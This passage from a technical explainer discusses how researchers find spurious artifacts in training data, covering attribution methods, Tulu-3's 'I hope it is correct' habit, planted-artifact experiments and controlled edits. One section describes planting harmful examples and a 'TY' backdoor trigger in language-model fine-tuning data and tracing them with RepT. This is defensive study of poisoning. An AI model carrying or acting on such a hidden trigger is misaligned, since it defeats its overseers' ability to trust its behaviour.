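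The nearly equal values for the two predictions raise doubts about the method. Han and colleagues interpret them as evidence that the model detects the overlap even when it predicts "not implied", but influence scores that simply favoured training pairs resembling the test pair would produce the same result. They also infer from the lower value for ordinary MNLI pairs that the model relies less on overlap there, but those pairs usually have less overlap to rely on than HANS pairs, which all have complete overlap. They accept that finding an artifact in the most influential examples is necessary but not sufficient for concluding that the model used it.

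Their approach needs someone to name the pattern before the calculation starts, but it gives a number for each test example, and testing another hypothesis takes little extra work once the influence scores exist. The same paper also explains why feature attribution might not suggest such a hypothesis. Training examples that contained the test input's most important word tended to be more influential in sentiment analysis, but not in natural language inference.

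### Punctuation and common words in hate speech detection

The other two cases in the 2022 paper are closer to real discovery, because Pezeshkpour and colleagues did not know in advance what they would find. For these cases, they chose integrated gradients as the feature attribution method and relative influence with gradients as the TFA method, based on the results for IMDB and HANS.

Maarten Sap and colleagues showed in 2019 that hate speech detectors tend to give higher toxicity scores to posts in African-American Vernacular English. Starting from this finding, Pezeshkpour and colleagues trained BERT on 5,000 tweets from a dataset labeled as hate speech, offensive or non-toxic, then looked for causes among the tweets that the model misclassified.

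Reading the most influential training tweets did not help. They saw some difference between the influential tweets for correct and incorrect predictions, but nothing they could name as a fault in the data. The token lists were more useful. From these they first removed every word in a lexicon of hate speech, on the grounds that such words really do indicate toxicity and so are not artifacts. The top remaining tokens were:

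- with feature attribution, a full stop, "you", "@", "the", a colon and "&";
- with TFA, "@", "white", "trash", an exclamation mark, "you" and "is".

Some of these tokens are more convincing as artifacts than others, such as the colon, which has no obvious connection with abuse. But "trash" is a common insult, and abuse often addresses somebody, so "you" and "@", which begins a username on Twitter, might correlate with toxicity even in a carefully labelled sample. Several of the tokens are also among the most common in any collection of tweets, and a plain count doesn't show whether they appeared more often than their frequency would predict. The two rankings based only on the data also placed "is", "trash", "the" and the full stop high, which supports a correlation with the label. In a later test, masking the listed tokens changed more predictions than masking random ones.

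The investigators shaped the lists the method produced by looking only at misclassified tweets and excluding the words in the lexicon. Without the lexicon, insults would probably have filled the top places, but the exclusion also meant that the search couldn't find an artifact among those words. A word can be an insult in general use and harmless among speakers of a particular dialect, so the exclusion may have hidden part of the bias that prompted the search. None of the listed tokens clearly belongs to the dialect, and the discovery doesn't explain the original symptom.

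### Questions of the form "Is X the same as Y?"

BoolQ is a dataset of yes-or-no questions, each with a Wikipedia passage that contains the answer. Pezeshkpour and colleagues trained BERT on about 8,000 of them and read the most influential training examples for test questions it got wrong. They found that these examples often had the same form as the test question. For "Is veterinary science the same as veterinary medicine?", the most influential training question was "Is that basil the same as sweet basil?", which resembles it only in wording.

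For each test question that contained "same", they then trained the word-count classifier to separate the ten most influential training examples from the ten least influential. For half of these questions, "same" was among the ten words with the largest weights.

This is weaker support than it may appear, because Pezeshkpour and colleagues picked these test questions for containing "same", and instance attribution tends to favour training examples that resemble the test example. A model that understood such questions perfectly might give a similar result. The form also doesn't predict either answer across the dataset, so, as they note in a footnote, it doesn't strictly meet the definition of an artifact. Only paraphrasing the questions could test the suspicion that the model reacts to their exact wording instead of their meaning.

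Of the four cases, BoolQ depended most on the investigators' judgment. Instance attribution narrowed thousands of training examples to a few worth reading, but a person had to notice that a question about basil and a question about vets had something in common. Pezeshkpour and colleagues don't report how many other resemblances they noticed and dropped, so we can't tell from this case how often this kind of reading leads to a real fault.

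### A closing phrase in Tulu-3's training data

All these searches start from a model's predictions on a validation set. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, start from the training data and need neither a validation set nor labels. One of their cases is Tulu-3, an open language model that the Allen Institute for AI built from Meta's Llama-3.1. Its developers released the fine-tuning data, which consists of pairs of prompts and responses. Because the responses are free text, an artifact in this data links a feature of the prompt to an irrelevant feature of the response, rather than a word to a fixed label.

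A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts a language model's internal activations into a more readable form. It computes a longer vector a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc) from an activation vector x, then approximates x as W_dec a + b_dec. Training penalises it for using many entries of a at once, so each entry, called a latent, tends to respond to a single recognisable concept, such as mentions of dogs. Jiang and colleagues used an existing autoencoder for Llama 3.3 70B with 65,536 latents. A language model describes a latent by comparing ten phrases that activate it with ten that don't. Llama 3.3 only processes the text, so the method can analyse data for any other model.

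The search for correlations has four steps:

1. Run the texts through the reading model and record whether each latent is present or absent in each text.
2. For each pair of latents, calculate how much more often they occur together than chance would predict.
3. Discard pairs with similar descriptions, such as "dog" and "pet", since their correlation is obvious.
4. Read the texts behind the remaining pairs and work out what they have in common.

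The measure in step 2 is normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(i, j) = log[P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j))] / (−log P(i, j))

The NPMI of two latents is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they only ever occur together. Suppose one latent is present in 2% of prompts, another in 2% of responses, and both in 1.5% of examples. If they were independent, both would be present in 0.04% of examples. Their NPMI is about 0.86.

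In tests with unusual combinations planted in ordinary text, such as Croatian with many emojis, the method recovered the planted pairs more reliably than a language model that read the same texts. But 65,536 latents form about two billion pairs, and Jiang and colleagues expect a person to review the top pairs and decide which matter.

In a sample of 10,000 Tulu-3 examples, latents for mathematics, lists and LaTeX in the prompt co-occurred with latents for "hope" in the response. The researchers read the examples and found mathematical solutions that ended with "I hope it is correct". They then compared parts of the dataset and identified five features of the prompt that might trigger the phrase, including several numbered parts and a named character.

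So far this was only a correlation in the data. To test whether Tulu-3 had learned the pattern, Jiang and colleagues ran the model on new prompts that varied the five features. Tulu-3 used the phrase, especially when a problem had several parts and a character, and this included some programming problems. It used the phrase less for problems with one part and no character. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta fine-tuned from the same base model, never used it.

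That comparison suggests the habit came from Tulu-3's fine-tuning data, but Meta's fine-tuning could also have removed a habit that the base model had. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Chunky Post-Training*. A model they fine-tuned on the same data without the phrase never produced the phrase. They also found that the pattern occurs in over 100,000 of roughly 940,000 training examples, and that 93% of responses contain the phrase if the prompt has parts marked "1." and "2."

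Murray and colleagues traced the habit in the opposite direction, using a tool called TURF that starts from an unwanted response. A language model first describes each training prompt and each training response in ten short phrases. TURF then finds the 1,000 response descriptions most similar to the unwanted behaviour and counts which descriptions recur among the prompts paired with those responses. The method resembles a token list, but it counts descriptions instead of tokens and uses similarity instead of influence. For the closing phrase, TURF pointed to prompts that pose problems with two related parts.

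In another case, Tulu-3 answered ordinary questions with computer code when the questions used formal vocabulary. Descriptions of formal vocabulary accounted for 831 of the 1,000 matches. As with the hate speech tokens, this count is weak evidence if the description is common throughout the data. But a simple search supports the link between formal vocabulary and code. The word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times, and 85% of those occurrences are in a single programming dataset.

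Jiang and colleagues found that the developers had told the language model that wrote the solutions to end them with "I hope it is correct". *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a paper on a related family of models, reproduces a similar instruction to give the final answer followed by that sentence. The prompt that generated the problems, printed in *Tulu 3* (2024), specifies a problem based on a given persona, with no more than two sub-problems. This would explain why characters and multiple parts appear alongside the phrase.

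Counting common closing sentences would probably have uncovered the phrase without the autoencoder, because it ends more than a tenth of all the training responses. That makes it a fairly easy case, although a language model that Jiang and colleagues used to look for correlations in the same 10,000 examples missed it. The autoencoder's more distinctive contribution was to connect the phrase with features of the prompt that no word count would list, such as the presence of a character. People then had to recognise that the correlation was odd, choose the five features and write the test prompts.

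The test prompts were essential because the developers' template produced the character, the multiple parts and the mathematics together, so any of these features could be the trigger in the training data. A programming problem with a character and two parts has the first two features without the mathematics, and it serves the same purpose as a counter-evidence example. Jiang and colleagues could write such a prompt only after they had named the features.

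## Experiments with planted artifacts

When Pezeshkpour and colleagues searched tweets and BoolQ for artifacts, they couldn't know how many they had missed, because nobody has a complete list of the artifacts in those datasets. Planting an artifact avoids this problem. Experimenters add a known pattern to the training data, train a model, check that the model relies on the pattern, and then test whether a method or a person can find it.

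Experimenters need to check that the model uses the planted pattern, because a model may not use every pattern in its training data. If an experimenter planted "soundtrack" in reviews but the model relied on "wonderful" instead, an attribution method that highlighted "wonderful" would be correct.

### Making the right answer certain

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, remove this uncertainty by making the original features unreliable. Their procedure has two steps:

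1. Keep each example's label with probability r and flip it otherwise. With two labels, a model that uses only the original features then has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r).
2. Change part of each input according to its new label, for instance by adding a watermark to every image whose new label is positive.

If r is 0.5, the new labels are coin flips, and a model that gets 95% of a test set right must rely almost entirely on the watermark. If r is 0.8, a model that ignores the watermark can get at most 80% right. A model that clearly exceeds 80% must use the watermark, but may also use the original features.

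In 2020, Julius Adebayo's team published an experiment without this safeguard. They put dogs and birds on different backgrounds and treated the background as the only correct attribution. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same data and found that it could also classify the images from the animals alone.

They measure the share of the total attribution, ignoring signs, that falls in the region the manipulation can change. This region includes places where a watermark could have been but isn't, since a model may predict "negative" because a corner is empty. If r is 0.5 and the model is nearly perfect, the share should be close to 100%.

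They trained 100 image classifiers on pairs of similar bird species, using one of five manipulations for each: a watermark, blurring, noise, or a change of brightness or hue. They then applied five attribution methods to the roughly 70 classifiers that exceeded 95% accuracy. No method consistently put close to 100% of its attribution in the manipulated regions. The best was SHAP, which approximates Shapley values. On average, it put 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image, compared with 40% for random scores. The methods also tended to detect a watermark's presence better than its absence, so their explanations of negative predictions could mislead.

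In a text experiment, Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in those labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. They then looked at attention weights, which determine how much each word contributes to the network's summary of a text. The model was over 97% accurate, but the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words, received only 8.6% of the attention. In a variation, only the articles in the second half of each review matched the label. Over 11 training runs, these received 12.0% of the attention on average, while the uninformative articles in the first half received 12.6%.

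They also tested models that select a few words and then classify the text from those words alone. These models nearly always selected the articles in the simple version, but often included meaningless articles in the variation. The text experiments did not cover gradients or integrated gradients, so they provide little evidence about the methods that Pezeshkpour and colleagues used on reviews and tweets.

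Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an attribution method before using it on a real model. The test is to train a model that must use a known feature and check that the method highlights that feature.

### Signals that the user doesn't know about

Someone who debugs a real model doesn't know which region to check. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an engineer who receives a network for detecting knee arthritis from X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the images.

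The three tasks were estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and recognising ten breeds of dog. The planted signals were a tag with the letters "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. Each signal appeared in only one class, such as hand X-rays of children before puberty.

To confirm that a model relied on a signal, they added the signal to images that lacked it and that the model had not assigned to the signal's class. They then measured how often the model switched to that class, and called this rate the "spurious score". They classed a model as spurious if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class.

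They tested three kinds of explanation:

- Feature attribution, with gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients over noisy copies of an image) and guided backpropagation (which discards negative values as it passes gradients back through the network).
- Concept activation, with a method called TCAV. The user supplies example images of a concept, and TCAV measures how strongly a class's score responds when the network's internal representation moves towards that concept.
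- Instance attribution, with influence functions. The researchers calculated these on a linear model that imitated the network.

For feature attribution, they compared pairs of maps with a measure of visual similarity called SSIM. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the results for integrated gradients, where the "ideal map" highlights only the planted signal:

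| Maps compared | Hands, tag | Dogs, tag | Hands, blur | Dogs, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious model on an image with the signal, and the ideal map | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Spurious and normal model on an image without the signal | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Spurious and normal model on an image with the signal | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Normal model on an image with the signal, and the ideal map | 0.46 | 0.77 | – | – |

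The top row simulates a user who knows the signal and picks an image that contains it. Integrated gradients highlighted the tag fairly well but not the blur, and the other three methods showed the same contrast. Visibility may not be the only reason for this difference, because a blurred background covers a much larger area than a tag. When Zhou and colleagues varied the visibility of a single manipulation, for example by changing a watermark's font size, only SHAP on watermarks consistently gave more attribution to the more visible versions.

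The bottom row gives the clearest evidence of false alarms, which make a highlighted tag a weak sign that a model uses it. In the dog photos, the normal model ignored the tag, yet its map resembled the ideal map almost as closely (0.77) as that of the spurious model, which relied on the tag (0.79). With plain gradients, the normal model's map was slightly closer (0.76 compared with 0.71). SSIM may exaggerate the resemblance if both maps are blank over most of the image, but that would affect the spurious model's maps too.

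The second row simulates a user who doesn't know the signal and sees only images without it. Adebayo and colleagues reason that if the two models' maps look alike, nothing will alert the user. Guided backpropagation's maps were quite similar, at 0.75 for the hand X-rays with the tag. But integrated gradients scored 0.35, which is weak similarity by the paper's own scale, so its maps did differ. Interpreting that difference would require knowing how much the maps of two normal models differ when they start from different random weights. In practice, the user has just one model and nothing to compare its maps with.

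TCAV revealed reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested those as concepts, but not on the blur. It also produced fewer false alarms than feature attribution. Its scores for ordinary concepts such as the wrist and finger joints did not differ significantly between spurious and normal models, so a radiologist who tested only anatomical concepts would have had no warning. A related method, ACE, proposes concepts automatically by dividing images into segments, but it isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

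Influence functions also depended on the choice of test image. If the model relied on the signal and the test image contained it, more of the top-ranked training images contained it too. A user still had to pick such a test image and notice what the training images shared. One common quality check for instance attribution measures the share of top-ranked training images that belong to the test image's class. This share was higher for the spurious models, so the check could have made a user trust them more.

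### What people concluded from the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for deployment, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and did not warn the other. These are the median ratings:

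| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods led unwarned participants to reject a spurious model, and that among warned participants only TCAV did. The median ratings are a little more favourable to the methods. Without a warning, every group that saw explanations gave the spurious model a median rating of 3, compared with 4 for the group that saw only predictions, and the researchers mark these differences as statistically significant. The unwarned groups that saw SmoothGrad or TCAV also rated the spurious model lower than the normal one. The explanations seem to have made people more doubtful, but not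 enough to reject the model. With influence functions, people were equally doubtful about the normal model, which suggests general caution.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is a partial reply. According to its subtitle, some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. The paper proposes a way to compare types of explanation on this task.

Analysing many maps together might also help. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that most such analyses examine one image at a time and lack statistical tests for the whole dataset. Its method divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by attribution, and tests whether the rankings differ between models. The engineer in the knee example couldn't use this method without other models for comparison.

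### Naming planted words in film reviews

Pezeshkpour and colleagues ran a smaller user study with more encouraging results. They planted three kinds of artifact in IMDB reviews:

- Adjectives. They chose six common, neutral adjectives and inserted one before a noun phrase in each positive review that had one.
- First names. In positive reviews, they replaced people's names with six very common ones.
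- Pronouns. They left male pronouns only in positive reviews and female pronouns only in negative ones, and replaced the others with "they", "them" or "their".

In the test set, they put the artifacts into reviews of both kinds, so the words no longer predicted the label. They then randomly chose reviews the model misclassified. Some of these errors may have been unrelated to the planted words, but many of the reviews should have been counter-evidence examples.

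Nine graduate students who worked on language processing or machine learning took part. Each completed three tasks and saw ten reviews per task. The explanation method and the kind of artifact were different in each task. The researchers told the students that artifacts were correlations between the sentiment label and the presence or absence of specific words. The students could also type new texts into the model and see its predictions.

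| Explanation | Planted words correctly named | Queries to the model | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance attribution (relative influence) | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Feature attribution (integrated gradients) | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| TFA (relative influence + gradients) | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

The instance attribution result supports the concern that people can't easily tell what makes a long training review influential. Pezeshkpour and colleagues report that most participants gave up early with this method. The low number of queries is consistent with that, but participants spent almost as long on the task as with feature attribution.

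The advantage of TFA over feature attribution is less certain. Only nine people used each method, so one person can noticeably change the result. The 3.7%, for example, would result if one participant had named a third of the planted words and the other eight had named none. The random pairing of methods with artifacts may also have given one method more of the easier artifacts.

The study also lacked a group that saw no explanations. A student who knew that the artifacts were words could have guessed some by reading ten misclassified reviews and querying the model. Participants made more queries with the more successful methods, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from extra testing rather than the explanations themselves, though good explanations may have given people more ideas to test.

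### Whether the two user studies conflict

The studies differ in so many ways that their results are largely compatible:

| | Adebayo and colleagues | Pezeshkpour and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 200, about half with experience of training models | 9 graduate students in the field |
| Planted signal | A visual signal in dog photos | Words in film reviews |
| Hint | None for one group, a warning for the other | Artifacts are words that correlate with sentiment |
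| Information | Predictions, with or without explanations | Explanations and free queries to the model |
| Task | Rate whether to deploy the model | Name the artifacts and their labels |

The students' hint excluded abstract artifacts and most properties of the text, such as its length or layout, so they knew what kind of answer to give but not which words to look for. Their test reviews also contained the planted words. The study therefore falls somewhere between the known and unknown signals of Adebayo and colleagues, closer to the known ones. A list of tokens has no blur to detect, and the study included no comparable artifact.

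The results still conflict somewhat. Even after a warning, participants in the larger study did not reject the spurious model on the basis of SmoothGrad, whereas the students found nearly a third of the planted words with integrated gradients. This may be because the students could query the model with counterfactual edits to test a candidate artifact, while participants in the rating task had no such way to confirm a suspicion.

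Neither study tested TFA under the hardest conditions, with no hint about the kind of artifact and an ordinary validation set.

### A patch that the test image lacks

To test whether TFA can reveal an artifact that the test inputs lack, Bacha and George planted a red square in the bottom right corner of training images of sheep. They then fine-tuned an image classifier to distinguish sheep from cows. The classifier often mistook sheep for cows in the test images, which had no square.

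For one such error, they used Grad-CAM, a common feature attribution method for images, which highlighted mainly the sheep. The most influential training images showed sheep with the square, and TFA highlighted the square. They also varied the proportion of images with the square. As that proportion rose, the classifier's accuracy on sheep fell and TFA gave the square's pixels more weight. This is some evidence against a false alarm, since a method that reacted to any red square probably would not track the model's reliance on the square so closely.

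However, the square was easy to find. If every sheep in the training set had one, any sheep image that instance attribution returned would have contained it, and a person would have noticed it without a TFA map. TFA would be more useful for a pattern that people overlook, such as the blurred background, which this experiment did not test.

Bacha and George also checked whether TFA highlights the pixels that matter for training. They describe the check as masking training images and retraining, but it consists of a single extra training step:

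1. Train a small network on 90% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes.
2. For each of 50 test images, find the 20 most helpful images among the remaining 10%.
3. Keep the k% of pixels in each of these images that TFA scores highest, and replace the rest with the dataset's average.
4. Update the model once on the masked image and measure the change in the test image's loss.
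5. Repeat with a random k% of pixels.

| Pixels kept | Change in loss, top TFA pixels | Change in loss, random pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.156 | −0.083 |
| 20% | −0.078 | +0.083 |
| 50% | −0.066 | −0.009 |
| 70% | −0.100 | −0.079 |
| 100% | −0.218 | −0.218 |

A negative number means the update helped. The top pixels helped more than random ones, and the difference was statistically significant up to 60%. But the top 10% helped more than the top 50%, which is odd if restoring more pixels simply adds useful information. The masked images are unnatural, which may have affected the results.

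The experiment also measures something close to what the method is designed to compute. The cosine of two gradients estimates how one small update on a training image would affect a test image, and the experiment measures the effect of one small update. The experiment does not show which pixels shaped the model over its whole training, and the masked images were not part of that training.

### Planted training data in language models

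Similar experiments with language models plant whole training examples. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on ordinary instructions mixed with one of these:

- 250 harmful examples among 4,750 ordinary ones.
- A backdoor, which is a hidden trigger for unwanted behaviour. They changed 5% of 5,000 examples so that the prompt began with "TY" and the response had a different sentiment.
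- 100 examples with a factual error among 900 ordinary ones. One version replaced silver's symbol, Ag, with Na, and another replaced Canada with Korea.

Models fine-tuned on the mixed data learned the planted behaviour. They showed the harmful and backdoor behaviour in over 99% of tests and made the factual errors in 78–87%. Models fine-tuned on clean data showed the harmful behaviour in at most 11.4% of tests and never showed the backdoor behaviour or made the factual errors.

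Their method, representation gradient tracing or RepT, avoids gradients with respect to the model's billions of parameters. It gives each example a signature made of two vectors from one layer of the network:

h(z) = [H_last, g_first]

H_last is the network's internal representation at the last token of the prompt, which summarises the input. The other vector, g_first, is the gradient of the loss with respect to the representation at the first token of the response. It shows how that representation would have to change to make the response more likely. A training example's score is the cosine between its signature and the test example's.

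The table gives the share of planted examples among the 100 highest-scoring training examples, as a range over the three models. For each model, the best alternative is the top performer among six existing methods and a variant of one of them.

| Planted data | Share of training data | RepT | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 5% | 98–100% | 43–56% |
| Backdoor | 5% | 99.9–100% | 5–10% |
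| Ag → Na | 10% | 94–98% | 39–53% |
| Canada → Korea | 10% | 88–92% | 34–45% |

The other methods did little better on the backdoor than picking examples at random. Li and colleagues attribute some of the poor results to the fact that short responses tend to have longer gradients, which distorts dot products.

RepT clearly retrieves the planted examples, but this may reflect similarity rather than influence, as with embedding scores. A harmful test prompt resembles harmful training prompts, and every backdoor prompt begins with the same two letters. Deleting the retrieved examples and retraining would be a stronger test of influence.

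The searches also began with a test example that already showed the unwanted behaviour. For the backdoor, this was a prompt containing "TY". A tester who didn't know the trigger would probably never write such a prompt, just as the engineer in the knee example might examine only X-rays without the tag.

RepT can also score each token of a training response. It normalises the gradient at each token, sums the normalised gradients over the test response, and takes the dot product of that sum with the gradient at each training token. Li and colleagues support this with one illustrated example and give no success rate for token scores. In the example, the model answered "Na" to a question about element 47, which is silver, and the heatmap highlighted "Na" in the training responses. A text search for the wrong answer would have found the same token.

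### Hypotheses about natural errors

A study can also use natural errors instead of planted artifacts if it tests people's hypotheses afterwards, as Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) did in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*. They trained an image model on COCO and examined where it failed to detect five kinds of object, such as giraffes and broccoli. They used two slice discovery algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, to group images with many errors, and compared these groups with random selections of misclassified images.

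Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 groups of 20 images. For each group, they gave a hypothesis about where the model did badly, such as "broccoli on pizza". The researchers then searched for other images that matched each hypothesis and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a hypothesis as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points below the average for that object. They found enough matching images for 136 of the 180 hypotheses.

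| Images shown | Correct hypotheses | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 6.7 points |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 7.9 points |
| Domino | 73% | 6.8 points |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Hypotheses were no more likely to be correct when a group seemed coherent. For groups from the two algorithms, 61% of all hypotheses were correct, compared with 60% of those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images. All three people who saw the same group agreed on a description for only 25% of the groups, and all three disagreed for 30%.

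Johnson and colleagues suggest that the algorithms cause part of the problem because they look for errors. Even if a model recognises broccoli on pizza as often as other broccoli, an algorithm may collect 15 failures that involve pizza and leave out the successes, and a person will see a convincing pattern. One remedy they propose is to show people counter-evidence, such as pizza images where the model did find the broccoli.

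The same risk applies to heatmaps and token lists, which also show selected examples. However, a correct hypothesis in this study identifies only where the model fails. For example, broccoli may be hard to detect on pizza because it is small and partly covered, even if the training data contains no artifact.

### What planting cannot show

Natural artifacts are often weaker and less consistent than planted ones. The red square always sat in the same corner, and the hospital tag always appeared with one class. In the invented film reviews, however, "soundtrack" appears in only 5% of the texts and sometimes appears with the other label. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) notes that shortcut features can vary in location, occur with different task features, or appear in only some of the images. The choice of models can add to this difference. Adebayo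 and colleagues studied models with spurious scores above 0.85 or below 0.1, and a model that relies partly on a natural artifact could easily score in between.

A method that misses a strong planted artifact will probably miss a fainter natural one of the same kind, but finding the strong one is much weaker evidence that the method would find the fainter one. Even failures may not fully generalize to natural artifacts, because a network trained on coin-flip labels has nothing to learn except the planted feature and may represent it differently from a network that also learns the task.

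The correct attribution is less certain when the experiment is more realistic. In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues raised r so that the original features became informative again. With a nearly perfect model and r = 0.5, the planted feature should get all the credit. At r = 0.9, Shapley values only guarantee it at least 60%, so attributions of 65% and 95% could both be right.

We also can't use planted artifacts to measure how often a method's suggestions would be correct on an ordinary dataset, because that depends on how many artifacts the dataset has and how many harmless features look like artifacts. Zhou and colleagues propose using generative models to plant more realistic features. These would be harder to spot than a watermark, but experimenters could still plant only the artifacts they can imagine.

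## Editing inputs by rule to test a suspected artifact

In an ordinary dataset, a tester who suspects an artifact can edit the suspected feature in real inputs and check whether the model's predictions change. Edits that follow a fixed rule, such as "replace 'soundtrack' with 'camerawork'", suit this test because a short program can make thousands of them and other people can repeat the test exactly.

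### The edit and its control

The test is a controlled experiment:

1. Choose inputs that contain the suspected feature.
2. Make the target edit, which changes the feature and as little else as possible.
3. Make a control edit on a separate copy of each input. It should disturb the input about as much as the target edit but leave the feature alone.
4. Compare how often the prediction changes under the two edits.

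The control is necessary because some predictions change after almost any edit. If a classifier gives a review a 51% chance of being positive, replacing "ending" with "finale" may change the prediction to negative.

A target edit can remove the feature, reverse it or add it. Removing "8/10" leaves a review without a rating, reversing it gives "2/10", and adding puts a rating into a review that had none. Some features allow only two of these, since "soundtrack" has no opposite. What the result means depends on what the edit does to the correct label:

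| Effect on the correct label | The prediction changes | The prediction stays |
|---|---|---|
| It stays the same ("soundtrack" becomes "camerawork") | The model relies on the word, provided that control edits change fewer predictions | No sign of reliance, but other clues may have kept the prediction in place |
| It flips (the praise becomes a complaint and "soundtrack" stays) | The model responds to the prose | The model relies on the word, or doesn't understand the complaint |

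A classifier can rely completely on a word even if removing that word flips few of its predictions. Suppose a classifier answers "positive" whenever a review contains "soundtrack", and otherwise judges the prose with 95% accuracy. Of 100 reviews with the word, 95 are actually positive. With the word removed, the classifier judges the prose and still answers "positive" for about 90 of them. Only 9 or 10 predictions flip, although the word alone had determined all 100.

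On 100 negative reviews that mention a soundtrack, the same edit would flip about 95 predictions. Adding the word to 100 negative reviews that lack it would also flip about 95. Adding is often more practical because reviews without the word are far easier to find than counter-evidence examples, but an inserted word can easily sound out of place.

### Ratings in film reviews

Before Pezeshkpour and colleagues compared attribution methods on IMDB, they edited the ratings in their 100 test reviews in three ways:

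| Edit | A positive review with "8/10" then has | Predictions that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the rating | No rating | 9% |
| Subtract the rating from 10 | "2/10" | 34% |
| Use the opposite extreme | "1/10" | 38% |

The correct label is the same in every version. Removal probably flipped few predictions because a review that ends in "8/10" usually also contains praise, which supports the same label. Reversal makes the rating contradict the prose. The difference between 34% and 38% is only four reviews, too few to show that the model treats a 1 differently from a 2.

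Ross and colleagues had suggested that their own classifier may ignore the content of a review that contains a score. The classifier in the 2022 experiment did not rely on ratings alone, since at least 62% of its predictions stayed the same after the rating was reversed. However, the probability of the original label also fell after the edits, so the ratings may have influenced many of the predictions that did not change.

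Pezeshkpour and colleagues report no control edit for the ratings. A control could change "8/10" to "9/10", or change another number in the review, such as the film's running time. Comparing removal with reversal partly serves this purpose. If the model were reacting to any edit, deleting the rating should have flipped about as many predictions as reversing it.

### Masked words in tweets

The candidate artifacts for the hate speech classifier were words and punctuation marks that had ranked high in the attribution scores for misclassified tweets. Pezeshkpour and colleagues replaced each one with BERT's mask token, a placeholder for a hidden word, and counted the flips:

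| Masked token | Predictions that flipped |
|---|---|
| "white" | 33.3% |
| "you" | 13.6% |
| "the" | 12.7% |
| "is" | 12.5% |
| Full stop | 12.1% |
| Colon | 11.1% |
| "@" | 10.5% |
| Exclamation mark | 7.6% |
| "&" | 7.1% |
| "trash" | 5.0% |
| A random token (average of ten runs) | 1.8% |

Every candidate had a higher flip rate than a random token, but a random token is a poor control for a word as common as "is". Many random tokens are fragments of usernames or web links, and hiding one fragment of a link removes almost nothing, while hiding "is" breaks a sentence's grammar. A common word may also occur several times in a tweet, and if the test masked every occurrence, it hid more of the text than the control did.

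Masking any one of "you", "the", "is", the full stop and the colon flips between 11% and 14% of predictions, yet these tokens have little in common except that they are frequent. The classifier may have learned five separate artifacts, or it may be sensitive to the loss of almost any frequent token. A fairer control for "is" would mask another common word, such as "to", in the same tweets and the same number of times. If that also flipped about 12% of predictions, "is" would no longer be a convincing artifact.

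The result for "white" has a different problem, because masking the word may change the correct label. *Like a Good Nearest Neighbor* (2023) shows tweets that contain "white trash" and are labelled "hate speech". Without "white", the insult no longer refers to race, and a careful annotator might call it offensive instead. The two labels are hard to separate. In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017), which introduced the dataset, a classifier mislabelled almost 40% of the hate speech. Some of the flips for "white" could therefore be correct responses to a changed tweet.

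The published flip rates combine all directions, but knowing the direction of each flip would help. If the classifier treats "is" as a sign of toxicity, masking the word should mostly move predictions towards "non-toxic". The rates also come without counts, so a rate of 33.3% could mean 5 flips in 15 tweets (95% confidence interval about 12% to 62%) or 50 in 150 (about 26% to 41%).

### Testing both edits on the same inputs

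If the target and control edits use different tweets, a difference in flip rates may come from the tweets. Making both edits on copies of the same inputs avoids this. Suppose a tester has 200 reviews that mention a soundtrack. The target edit replaces "soundtrack" with "camerawork", and the control edit replaces some other noun of similar frequency. These are the invented results:

| | Control edit flips the prediction | Control edit doesn't |
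|---|---|---|
| Target edit flips the prediction | 2 | 22 |
| Target edit doesn't | 2 | 174 |

The flip rates are 24/200 = 12% for the target edit and 4/200 = 2% for the control. To judge whether chance could explain the gap, one can ignore the 176 reviews that responded to both edits in the same way, since they don't favour either edit. That leaves 24 discordant reviews, which flipped under only one edit. If "soundtrack" were no more important than the other noun, each of these would be equally likely to flip under either edit, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 22 to 2, in either direction, is

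p = 2 × [C(24,0) + C(24,1) + C(24,2)] / 2²⁴ = 2 × (1 + 24 + 276) / 16,777,216 ≈ 0.00004

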